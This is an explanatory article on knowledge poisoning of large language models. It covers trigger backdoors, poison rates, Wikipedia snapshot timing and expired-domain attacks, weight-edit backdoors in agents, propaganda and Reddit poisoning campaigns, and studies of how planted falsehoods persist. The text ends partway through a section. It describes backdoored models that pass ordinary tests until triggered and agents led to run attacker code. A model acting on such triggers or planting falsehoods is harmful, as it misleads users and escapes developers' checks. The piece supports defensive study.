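# Knowledge poisoning of large language models, and why filtering data or limiting model capacity protects only in part

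## What knowledge poisoning is

Knowledge poisoning is the planting of false or manipulated content in the text that a large language model is trained on or retrieves, to change what the model says or does. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Such models are used in chatbots like ChatGPT, the AI summaries above web search results, and coding assistants. Developers take most of the training text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish, and many products also fetch web pages while answering a question. Both practices give outsiders a way to influence the answers.

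*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the poisoning of deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in training images and caused the trained network to misclassify the signs. The review covers 65 papers on attacks against language models. One of these, by Alexander Wan and colleagues in 2023, reported that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning than smaller ones. It also reported that filtering the data and limiting how much the model can learn gave only moderate protection and made the model less accurate on its ordinary tasks.

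### How a language model is built

A language model consists of numbers called parameters, often billions of them, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input text to give a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are useless.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, improves them. The training program takes a passage of text, usually from the web, and compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that actually follows. The loss is a number for how bad the prediction was: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs a loss of about 4.6. The program then computes the gradient, which records for each parameter how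 the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and it moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

This update is a gradient step. In practice, each step averages the loss over a batch of passages, and pretraining takes a very large number of steps. The formula contains no term for truth, so false sentences change the parameters by the same rule as true ones.

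Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on varied written instructions paired with good responses, and stages that reward answers preferred by human raters or automatic checks. Like pretraining, it works by gradient steps, but it uses much less data. The developer then normally fixes the model's parameters and releases it, and ordinary conversations don't change those parameters.

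The knowledge in a model's fixed parameters goes out of date, and retrieval-augmented generation partly makes up for that. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the method into two steps. First, a retriever converts the question and every document in a collection into lists of numbers, and selects the documents whose lists most closely resemble the question's. The model then writes an answer from the question and the selected documents. The collection may be an encyclopedia, a news archive or a set of financial reports. In AI search, it is in effect whatever the search engine returns.

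### One definition, two uses

An attacker can plant content in the training data, which changes the model's parameters, or in the document collection, which changes only the text the model is given. As a harmless example, Lu and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants a model to say that Hugh Grant played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. Grant was in the film, but Greg Wise played Willoughby. The attacker writes a passage claiming that newly catalogued studio contracts have corrected an old mistake in the cast lists.

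If this passage enters the training data, perhaps in many copies, training raises the probability of "Hugh Grant" after questions about Willoughby. The change remains after the original pages disappear from the web, and deleting a file can't remove it. If the passage enters only the document collection, the false answer appears when the retriever selects the passage and the model uses it, and deleting the passage ends the attack.

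Researchers define poisoning differently. Lu and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for training data and "knowledge poisoning" for document collections. Fendley and colleagues count only attacks on training as poisoning, and observe that some researchers limit the term to altered data while others include an altered training procedure. The wider sense of "knowledge poisoning", covering both training data and document collections, is more useful for anyone who runs a website or a chatbot, because a crawler may collect a planted page for the next model's training while a search tool fetches the same page for today's answer.

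### What an attacker chooses

Attacks differ along several largely independent dimensions. Fendley and colleagues developed their scheme because researchers had been using the same terms to mean different things. For example, some papers called an attack "stealthy" if it was hard to detect, while others used the word for attacks that need little data.

Poison in pretraining data reaches every product later built on the model, but an enormous amount of clean text dilutes it, and its effect must persist through post-training. Post-training datasets are smaller, and their examples directly shape how the assistant responds to requests. Poisoning a document collection that the model retrieves from works fastest and is easiest to undo.

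A **trigger** is a word, phrase or context in the input that switches on the planted behaviour. A behaviour that appears only with its trigger is called a backdoor. Early attacks on language models used odd strings such as "cf", while later ones used a grammatical pattern or writing style, which a reader is less likely to notice. Trigger-free poisoning needs no such signal, so the planted claim can surface whenever its subject comes up. An attacker who wants the general public to read a falsehood has little use for a trigger, because the public will never enter it. An attacker who expects to control a later input may prefer one, so that the model behaves normally in every test before then.

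**Clean or dirty labels.** Many training examples pair an input with an answer, or label. If the task is to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, "I like Joe Biden" with the label "positive" is a clean-label example, because a human would give the same answer. It would be a dirty-label example if the label were "negative". Clean-label poison can still do damage, e.g. by teaching the model to associate a particular name with praise, so the definition of knowledge poisoning has to include manipulated content as well as false content. The distinction between clean and dirty is not sharp, and Fendley and colleagues propose replacing it with a measure of how much human labellers disagree with the planted answers. They also point out that inserting a single "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

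**Amount.** The poison count is the number of poison examples. The poison rate is their share of the whole:

poison rate = poison examples ÷ all training examples

The number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data can lead to very different conclusions about the same attack. heise's *Data Poison in LLMs* describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 documents had no robust effect. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, a rate more than 20 times lower. The extra clean data did not prevent the backdoor in this experiment, although a developer who considered only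 the rate would expect it to dilute the poison.

**Aim.** The attacker may want the model to state a false fact, as in the Willoughby example, or to show a biased preference. Fendley and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 to 500 politically slanted responses among the instruction-tuning examples gave a model a slant that extended to topics outside those examples. The attacker may also want an agent, meaning a model that can run commands or use other software, to take a harmful action. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets can lead coding agents to execute an attacker's code. Finally, the attacker may simply want to sabotage the model, as in the 250-document experiment, where the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

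Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. They also measure performance on clean inputs, because people are more likely to inspect a model that has become visibly worse at everything. Fendley and colleagues describe a typical trade-off in which a higher poison rate raises the attack success rate, with diminishing returns beyond some point, but gradually lowers performance on clean inputs.

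### Neighbouring problems

A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces without anyone having planted it, for instance when it fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible. The reader sees a confident error whether the model is hallucinating or has been poisoned, and often the only way to tell which is to find the planted text.

Prompt injection is closer to knowledge poisoning, since both can use the same web page. In prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in the user's input or in a retrieved document, and the model obeys it as if it came from the user or developer. A poisoned document instead makes a claim that the model accepts as evidence. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the two as related but distinct. A document with both a false claim and a command belongs to both categories, and a defence that strips commands would leave the claim in place.

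An attacker can create a backdoor by editing a model's weights (its parameters) directly, without planting any text. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a technique called Lazarus, which changes fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside the network, so that a capable agent executes an attacker's command when a specific trigger appears. The technique needs no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). No filter on training data could stop this attack, so defenders have to inspect the weights themselves. Microsoft found that frontier AI agents can spot the anomalous edits.

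Sincere error on the web is the hardest thing to distinguish from poisoning in practice. A person who misremembers the cast of a film and writes "Hugh Grant" on a fan page is not poisoning, because they do not intend to mislead a model. But if an attacker planted the same error on an identical page, the training program would process both pages in the same way. A content filter can check for falsehood or strangeness, but not for intent. The distinction still matters for estimating risk, because honest mistakes tend to be scattered over many subjects, while an attacker can concentrate on one claim, repeat it and adapt it when a defence improves.

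### Hard cases

The definition has two tests. Somebody must intend to change a model's output or behavior, and the content must be false or manipulated. The effect doesn't matter, so a campaign that changes no model is still an attempt at poisoning. A page written without that intent is not poisoning, even if it misleads a million users. Four kinds of case are hard to classify with these tests.

Satire that a model takes literally is not knowledge poisoning, because poisoning has to be intentional. A model may well repeat the false claims in a mock news report, but the humorist wrote it for readers who know it is a joke, not for models. It is up to developers to fix this, and they can train a system to recognise the genre or the website.

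The Reddit group r/poisonai looks similar, but its posts meet both tests. Its members post absurd falsehoods so that AI companies will scrape them. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that one of their favourite inventions was that US Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In June 2026, the AI summary of the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that President Donald Trump had also died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) quotes one of the posts behind this claim, in which Vance dies at the age of 205 and Trump catches rabies from the vice president's bite. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action because the group is "clearly satire". That is fair for a human reader, but the members' stated purpose is to spoil the data.

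Dellinger attributes the false summary partly to the coordinated posts and partly to hallucinated connections between sources. The poisoned text was almost certainly in the document collection, not in the training data. DuckDuckGo's tool relied on models that other companies had trained, and the summary repeated a death date of June 7 within about two and a half weeks. That is enough time for a search tool to find a post, but very little time for the post to be used in training a new model.

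The Pravda network, a set of websites that spread Kremlin narratives, is usually cited as an example of a state publishing propaganda for crawlers. NewsGuard, an organisation that monitors misinformation, reported in early 2025 that the network deliberately saturates the internet with these narratives so that language models will use them. The network is covert, so observers have inferred its intent from outside. If they are right, it is a clear case of knowledge poisoning, however little effect it has, because the material is false and is intended to influence language models.

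How much it achieves is a separate question, and the measurements from 2026 differ widely:

| Study | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global Disinformation Index, October | Questions on contested topics with little or no mainstream coverage; two models, 128 answers each | About 70% of answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites |
| Demos, July | Questions about claims by one EU-sanctioned Russian outlet; five models, 3,000 answers | About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims; 52% rebutted them |
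| Princeton researchers, December | 6,000 questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda and from news reporting on Ukraine; five models, nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% of answers aligned with Kremlin narratives, even on questions about those narratives |

The highest figure comes from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which sought out topics where models have almost nothing else to retrieve. The British think tank Demos tested material from a single propaganda outlet, as InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports. The lowest figure comes from Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), which argues that earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it used too few questions. The choice of questions probably also explains much of the gap. A rate of 70% where reliable coverage is missing is compatible with a rate below 10% across a broad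 range of questions about the war. The difference suggests that attackers get the most for their effort on subjects that nobody else has written about.

An AI assistant that cites Russian state media has not necessarily been poisoned. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, examined 18,263 answers from four assistants during the 2026 Latvian election. It found that 34.6% of answers in Russian cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. But only 1% of these citations were to the Pravda network. Most were to overt state media and institutions, which publish for human audiences, and the answers were generally factual. Citations of hostile sources also did not become more common before the vote. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore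 attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants select sources in Russian, and less to coordinated interference. An attacker could exploit this weakness, but without an intent to change a model, it does not meet the definition of knowledge poisoning.

All of these studies look at finished answers. They can show that a system repeats a claim, but they can't easily show whether the claim is stored in the model's parameters or came from a search result. The campaigns they describe may well work mostly through search.

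When a company praises its own product, its intent is seldom in doubt. Marketing firms now offer "answer engine optimisation", which means arranging web content so that AI systems will mention a client. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective. Checking whether the claims are false can settle more of these cases than Ford's remark implies. A signed product page with accurate claims is advertising, even if the company wrote it with chatbots in mind. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported that the moderators of a Reddit community on biohacking had banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy, because sellers were covertly flooding the forum to get their posts into AI answers. Such a post is manipulated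 content even if every sentence in it is true of the product, because a reader, or a model trained to value first-hand accounts, will take a sales pitch for a customer's experience. The definition does not settle how to classify claims that are exaggerated but signed.

### The known ways in

For years, researchers studying poisoning assumed that an attacker could put examples into the training data, and they studied only the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) demonstrated two ways an outsider with little money and no inside access could insert those examples.

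One way to poison training data is to edit a public reference site. Wikipedia is a staple of training data (it supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model), and anyone can edit it. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site rather than the live version. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker can predict to the minute when the snapshot process will copy a given article. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot, even if a volunteer quickly removes it from the live page. The researchers recommended copying articles in random order, or holding new edits back until trusted moderators have had time to revert the bad ones.

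The other route uses expired web domains. Many large datasets of images and captions are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content from those addresses. If the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, someone else can buy it and serve different content from the same address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections. In a simulated attack on a model trained on LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. To check whether people were still downloading the listed content, the researchers bought some of the expired domains, returned only an error message, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

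These results concern datasets of captioned images, so applying them to language models is partly an inference, although text datasets have the same weakness if they are distributed as lists of addresses whose content can change. In principle, the publisher of the list can guard against this by including a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, so that a changed file no longer matches. After the disclosure, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted such checks. But the checks also reject files with harmless changes, which are very common. Of the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M, more than 4 million had at least one modified image within months of the dataset's release.

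Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already exploited expired domains. In one dataset they found a single suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator serving advertisements, and in LAION-400M they found nothing malicious. Their search covered two image datasets and stopped in 2022, so it provides little evidence about text collections today.

Attackers can also poison training data without exploiting timing or domains. Some instruction-tuning datasets accept examples from users or volunteers, so contributors can add data directly to post-training. Developers who train one agent on recordings of another agent's work on live websites also train on whatever those websites contained. Posting an ordinary web comment is the easiest method to try, though the developer's data preparation may remove the comment before training.

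The last route is the supply chain. Few organisations train a model from scratch, and most build on a downloaded dataset or checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's parameters. Fendley and colleagues note that the four most popular models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, had together passed 250 million downloads. Minnich and colleagues include poisoned checkpoints in their warning about coding agents. A team that receives a poisoned checkpoint never sees the examples used to poison it, so filtering its own data cannot remove what the model has already learned from them.

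## How a model comes to hold a planted false fact

Trigger-free poisoning works through ordinary training. Suppose many web pages describe the chipmaker Nvidia accurately, except that they give its founding year as 1990 instead of 1993. Each time the model trains on one of these pages, the gradient step makes "1990" slightly more probable after words such as "Nvidia was founded in". After enough repetitions, "1990" becomes more probable than "1993", and the model gives the wrong year to anyone who asks, though its other answers can stay the same.

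### Why identical falsehoods add up

*Swallowing the Poison Pills* (Peng, Wu and Chen, 2025) explains this with a simplified picture of how a model stores facts. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and one part of each layer, the feed-forward network, behaves roughly like an associative memory, which returns a value when given a key. The key *k* is a list of numbers representing the context, for example "Nvidia was founded in". The value is another list of numbers, which pushes the prediction towards a particular continuation, here "1993". The layer's parameters form a matrix *W*, and multiplying *W* by *k* retrieves the value, *Wk*.

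A poison example pairs the same key with a false value, *f*. In this picture, the loss is the squared distance between *f* and the value that the memory currently returns. One gradient step changes the matrix by

ΔW = γ (f − Wk) kᵀ

where γ is the step size and *kᵀ* is the key written as a row, which gives the product the same shape as *W*. Multiplying this change by the key shows what happens to the answer:

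ΔW k = γ ‖k‖² (f − Wk)

The term ‖k‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the key, so it is always positive. The retrieved value therefore moves straight towards the false one, covering a fraction γ‖k‖² of the remaining distance.

In a toy memory, the value lists the support for each possible year, and γ‖k‖² is 0.1. Before the attack, 1993 has a support of 1 and every other year has 0. One page with the year 1990 changes the support to 0.90 for 1993 and 0.10 for 1990, and a second page changes it to 0.81 and 0.19. After the seventh page, 1990 leads by 0.52 to 0.48, and the answer changes to 1990.

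Suppose instead that the seven pages contain honest mistakes, each with a different wrong year. The support for 1993 again falls to 0.48, but the lost support is spread over seven wrong years, none of which has more than 0.10, so the answer is still 1993. Peng and colleagues make the stronger claim that errors in unrelated directions produce an average update of about zero. That would be true, for example, if the memory stored the year as a single number, because a page that was three years too early and one that was three years too late would shift it by equal amounts in opposite directions. Exact cancellation is an idealisation, but the argument only requires that scattered errors don't give any one wrong year enough support to replace the true one.

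Under the same formula, the value retrieved for any other key *j* changes by γ (k·j)(f − Wk), where *k·j* measures how similar the two keys are. A reworded question about Nvidia's founding produces a similar key, so the model gives the false year there too. The answer to a question about the boiling point of water hardly changes, because its key is very different.

Pages that give the true year reduce the model's support for the false one. If pages with 1990 and 1993 arrive in random order and the steps are small, the support for 1990 settles near its share of the pages that give a founding year. Under this formula, an attack's success depends mainly on the other pages about the same fact, and very little on the rest of the web. A real model has dozens of layers that all change together, so the formula can't predict how many pages an attack would need.

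### Well-known and long-tail facts

To test the idea, Peng and colleagues paired ten well-known topics with obscure ones from the same fields, judging fame by Google searches and Wikipedia page views. They paired Nvidia, for instance, with Lattice Semiconductor, a much less famous chip company. They took accurate articles and altered one detail in each, such as a date, a place or a name, always making the same change. They then fine-tuned several models, which means training finished models further, on the altered articles. Finally, they asked each model repeatedly about the altered details.

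With 200 poison examples, the share of wrong answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose by 34.9 percentage points for well-known topics and 53.6 points for long-tail ones. It took roughly 40% fewer poison examples to do the same damage to long-tail facts.

Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Training may store a frequently mentioned fact in several parts of the network, so that an update that overwrites one copy leaves others intact. A famous topic also has many associations (Nvidia with graphics cards, gaming and AI), which may help the model retrieve the right answer when part of the memory is damaged. In line with the first explanation, small and compressed models were easier to poison. For the second, the researchers measured errors on related topics. Poisoning that targeted only Nvidia raised the error rate by about 42 points on Nvidia and about 15 points on its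 competitor AMD. When the target was a long-tail topic, the error rate rose by about 65 points on the target but by less than 7.5 points on neighbouring topics. The *k·j* term would produce this pattern if famous topics have more similar keys. The pattern also means that a famous fact is harder to poison directly but more vulnerable to attacks on related topics.

In practice, an attacker's pages would be a small part of the data, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 49 or 99 parts of clean text for each part of poison. The attack became weaker but still worked, and long-tail facts remained more vulnerable. At 99 to 1, error rates rose by at most about 20 points for well-known topics and 35 for long-tail ones. The clean text came from a general collection of Wikipedia articles, and presumably very little of it concerned the altered facts. According to the formula, such text should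 do little to counter the poison. Mixing in true statements about the same companies would have been a harder test of the attack.

The comparison with random errors supports the derivation only in part. At 99 to 1 and 200 examples, texts with one consistent change caused 32.8% more damage on well-known topics than texts with random changes in several places, and 65.4% more on long-tail topics. So consistency helps, but random errors also did considerable damage, which would not happen if they cancelled out. Part of the reason may be that Peng and colleagues counted every wrong answer as an error, whether or not it was the planted one, and scattered mistakes can easily make a model wrong without making it give any particular false answer. An attacker who wants people to believe a particular false answer, such as 1990, has more to gain from consistency than these percentages indicate.

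Ordinary tests did not reveal the attack. After 250 poison examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, had fallen only from 68.3% to 67.1%. In a separate study, 200 college-educated participants also did poorly at telling real facts from altered ones, with an average accuracy of 44% and lower accuracy on obscure topics.

### Medical falsehoods in a pretraining corpus

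Fine-tuning a model on a few hundred documents is much easier for an experimenter than poisoning its pretraining, where the model has to learn the falsehood from among billions of words. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated poisoning pretraining using The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. Most of The Pile's medical content comes from PubMed, a database of biomedical research with editorial controls, but a significant part comes from Common Crawl, a copy of the open web.

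Alber and colleagues trained models from scratch after replacing a small part of the training text with AI-written articles that contained medical misinformation but were made to resemble genuine research. According to their supplement, one set of models had 1.3 billion parameters and learned from 31.4 billion tokens. This set included an unpoisoned baseline and six versions with poison rates of 0.5% or 1%. They tested much lower rates on a second set of models, which had 4 billion parameters and learned from about 105 billion tokens. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as the name of a medical concept followed by "risks", and let it continue. Clinicians then judged whether each passage could harm a patient, without knowing which model had written it.

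Harmful answers increased significantly when as little as 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that one million of 100 billion tokens contained vaccine misinformation, spread over 2,000 articles, and that harmful content increased by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also produced more harmful text on medical subjects that the attack had not targeted.

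The 0.001% rate is a share of the whole corpus, including computer code and court opinions. The planted articles must have made up a far larger share of the text about vaccines, which is the share that matters in the associative-memory account.

The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on general language tests and on medical exams such as MedQA, which uses questions from licensing exams. A thousand-question exam on all of medicine has few questions about any one planted claim. That such tests miss the poisoning matters more than the modest size of the effect, because hospitals and developers rely on them to choose a model. Alber and colleagues therefore propose checking a model's answers against a database of medical relationships.

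The experiment was limited to models that were small even for their time and had not gone through post-training. The clinicians also counted harmful passages of any kind, so the 4.8% increase means that harmful statements became somewhat more frequent. It does not show that the models reliably repeated one specific falsehood.

### How long a planted fact lasts

Training usually continues after a model has seen a planted page, and later updates might erase what it learned. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how quickly this happens. They wrote five paragraph-length false facts that contradict common knowledge, such as that mammals first appeared on Earth 79 million years ago, and worded each in 200 different ways. They inserted these versions while fine-tuning PaLM-8B, a Google model with 8 billion parameters,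 on ordinary instructions. They then stopped inserting them and tracked how well the model could still predict each paragraph's key words.

Forgetting was rapid at first and then levelled off. After 200, 50 or even 10 presentations, the model still predicted some of the key words correctly 10,000 training steps later. When presentations continued at regular intervals, one every 1,200 steps was enough for perfect recall. Long-lasting memories appeared in models from 128 million to 24 billion parameters. Removing duplicate pages would not have prevented this, because the versions differed in wording.

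However, most of these experiments used batches of only two examples, so each planted paragraph accounted for half of a gradient step. (Sun and colleagues also tried batches of up to 32 on a smaller model.) A pretraining batch may contain hundreds or thousands of passages, so a single planted page has much less influence on the step. The finding that ten presentations are enough needs further testing before it is applied to pretraining.

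How long the model remembered a paragraph also depended on its content. Sun and colleagues compared each false fact with a sensible paragraph containing the same key words and with a version whose words they had shuffled at random. The model forgot both much faster than the false fact. The associative-memory formula suggests why it forgot the sensible paragraph faster. The size of an update depends on *f − Wk*, the difference between the new value and the current one. A sensible statement is already close to what the model predicts, so a surprising falsehood produces a larger update.

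The model also wrongly applied the planted number to other facts about mammals. After learning that mammals arrived 79 million years ago, it began to use 79 for their running speed, the distance they travelled and even their DNA content. A fact-checker who tests only the date would miss these errors.

Developers often update a model by continuing its pretraining on new text, which gives an attacker a chance to overwrite facts the model already has right. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied this case with four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They selected 52 facts and gave each a plausible wrong alternative, such as "tiger" for the fastest-running animal. They then trained the models on texts in various styles, from news to forum posts, in which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the statements were false. Because all the training text concerned these facts,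 the percentages are shares of the text on the subject and can't be compared with a poison rate such as Alber and colleagues' 0.001%.

Churina and colleagues define a model's belief as a preference between two answers:

ΔLL = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

The number is positive when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the false one, and negative when the false answer is more probable. In the models' written answers, the false version appeared 5–9% of the time when 10% of the texts were false, and 27–33% of the time when half were. When at least 90% were false, it appeared more than 55% of the time in every model and about 64% in the largest. This fits the idea that a planted claim competes with true statements about the same subject.

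During training on contradictory texts, false answers replaced correct ones, while the share of ambiguous answers stayed roughly constant at 25–35%. Answers tended to show little change for long periods of training, and then many flipped within a short time. Churina and colleagues take this as a sign that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches some critical level. A simpler mechanism may explain some of the pattern, since ΔLL can drift downwards for a long time and the answer changes only when ΔLL changes sign. Either way, a developer who monitors only the answers gets very little warning.

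In the 3-billion-parameter model, the preference for the false answer appeared mainly in the last third of its 36 layers. When the researchers copied the internal state of a clean model into one of these late layers, the correct preference returned for up to 56.8% of the flipped facts. The true answer was evidently still recoverable in many cases, although this became harder as the false preference grew stronger. Questions in Russian produced fewer false answers and more ambiguous ones than questions in English, the language of the poison.

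Two of Churina and colleagues' results conflict with other studies. First, their poisoned models became much worse at HellaSwag, a test of common sense, whereas Peng and colleagues and Alber and colleagues saw almost no change in their own benchmarks. The most likely reason is that Churina and colleagues trained only on the 52 facts, without ordinary text to preserve other abilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because training on true versions of the facts caused a much smaller decline. Second, Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for concrete, frequently mentioned facts than for specialised ones, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues report. This conflict is harder to resolve. Peng and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they compared matched pairs of topics, but neither study covers enough facts to settle the question.

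### What it means to hold a false fact

These studies measure different things: whether a model can complete a planted paragraph, to which of two answers it assigns a higher probability, and how often it answers a direct question wrongly. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether a model that holds a false belief also acts on it, as a person would, and found that it often does not.

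They trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, for example that the capital of France is Berlin. For comparison, they gave the same models equivalent training with true statements. Exposure was heavy, with 1,000 added statements for each target country, and false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens in the runs for which they report the share. They then tested the models directly by comparing the probability of the true capital with that of the planted one after phrases like "The capital of France is".

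The researchers also had the models play a game that never appeared in the training data. The board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the planted one. A simple program must pick the capital using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities. Each city has its own pattern of correct answers, and any two patterns differ in four places. The program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so it still finds the right one if a single answer is wrong. The planted capital can normally win only if the model's answers favour it on at least three of the four questions that separate it from the true capital, though two can be enough if the program breaks a tie in its favour. Since the program's rule is fixed, any change in its choices must come from the model's answers.

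| Model | Direct test: planted capital preferred after false training | Game: planted capital chosen, after true → false training | Game: true capital chosen, after true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
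| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

On the direct test, the models preferred the planted capital in 95.8–100% of cases, but training on the false fact raised the share of games that ended with the planted capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. A model could answer almost every direct question falsely and still lead the program to the right city in most games.

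The program's tolerance for single errors explains only part of this gap. Tian and Rizoiu tested the smallest model with several kinds of question. It chose the planted capital 100% of the time when given two cities and 94.5% of the time when given eight. But on a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, it chose the planted one only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for models with truthful training. So most of the effect had disappeared before the program combined any answers. One possible reason is that the false statements all followed five short sentence templates. In the associative-memory picture, the training changed the value stored under "the capital of France is", but a question about membership in a group produces a rather different key.

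However, counting only how often a model chose the planted capital understates the damage from the false training. Gemma-2-9B picked the true capital 26.4 points less often, but the planted one only 10.3 points more often. The other 16.1 points went to cities unrelated to the attack. When some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the combined pattern may be closest to a third city. An investigator who saw this mistake would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

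A model can also answer direct questions correctly and still act on the planted fact. In a weaker version of the attack, with 500 statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. An audit based on direct questions would have cleared these facts. Yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 game boards on which false training switched the smallest model from the correct choice to the planted one, and for 12 of 18 such boards in the next larger model. This happened because false training had nearly erased the true capital's lead. Among the facts that passed, its average lead in the smallest model had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15, measured in log probability per token. Later training on the true statements could restore the direct answers without restoring the correct choices in the games.

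Real misinformation usually comes as a story rather than a one-word fact like the name of a capital, so Tian and Rizoiu turned to the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, including cautions, and only 24 had been charged over allegedly lighting fires deliberately.

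The researchers trained a Qwen model on 100 passages from the false posts, mixed into ordinary text so that they made up 1.76% of the tokens. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text alone. They did each training run three times and gave each resulting model 12 requests, most of which asked for summaries or briefings about the fires without mentioning arson. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers claimed that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Seven of those 15 answers gave the planted number of arrests, 183, and the other eight gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for the planted number would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

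A second experiment separated the effect of the false number from that of the false wording. Models trained on passages that said "arrests for arson" falsely claimed arrests in 58.3% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. Models trained on passages that gave 183 but correctly described charges never made that claim, but they gave the number 183 in 41.7% of answers. The models had learned the two errors separately. Each condition had only 12 answers, from three training runs, but the wording had an effect in all three runs.

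As training went on, models trained on false posts repeated the planted number less often, but their answers still led to wrong conclusions. When Tian and Rizoiu asked how many people had been charged, these models answered "183" in 22 of 48 replies at an early point and in 3 of 48 at the end. Tian and Rizoiu then applied a fixed rule that checked each reply against thresholds of 50 and 100, both above the true figure of 24. Wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, because many replies now gave 133. Some of these errors were probably not due to the poison, since models trained on neutral text also drifted towards high numbers and ended with 68 wrong outcomes. The difference of 18 is therefore a better estimate of the damage than the full 86.

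### How deeply a planted claim can be held

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) report more worrying results in *Believe It or Not*. They wanted to find out whether developers could deliberately change a model's beliefs for safety purposes, but their method resembles a very thorough poisoning attack. For each false claim, they had an AI model write 40,000 documents of many kinds, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all written as if the claim were true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result.

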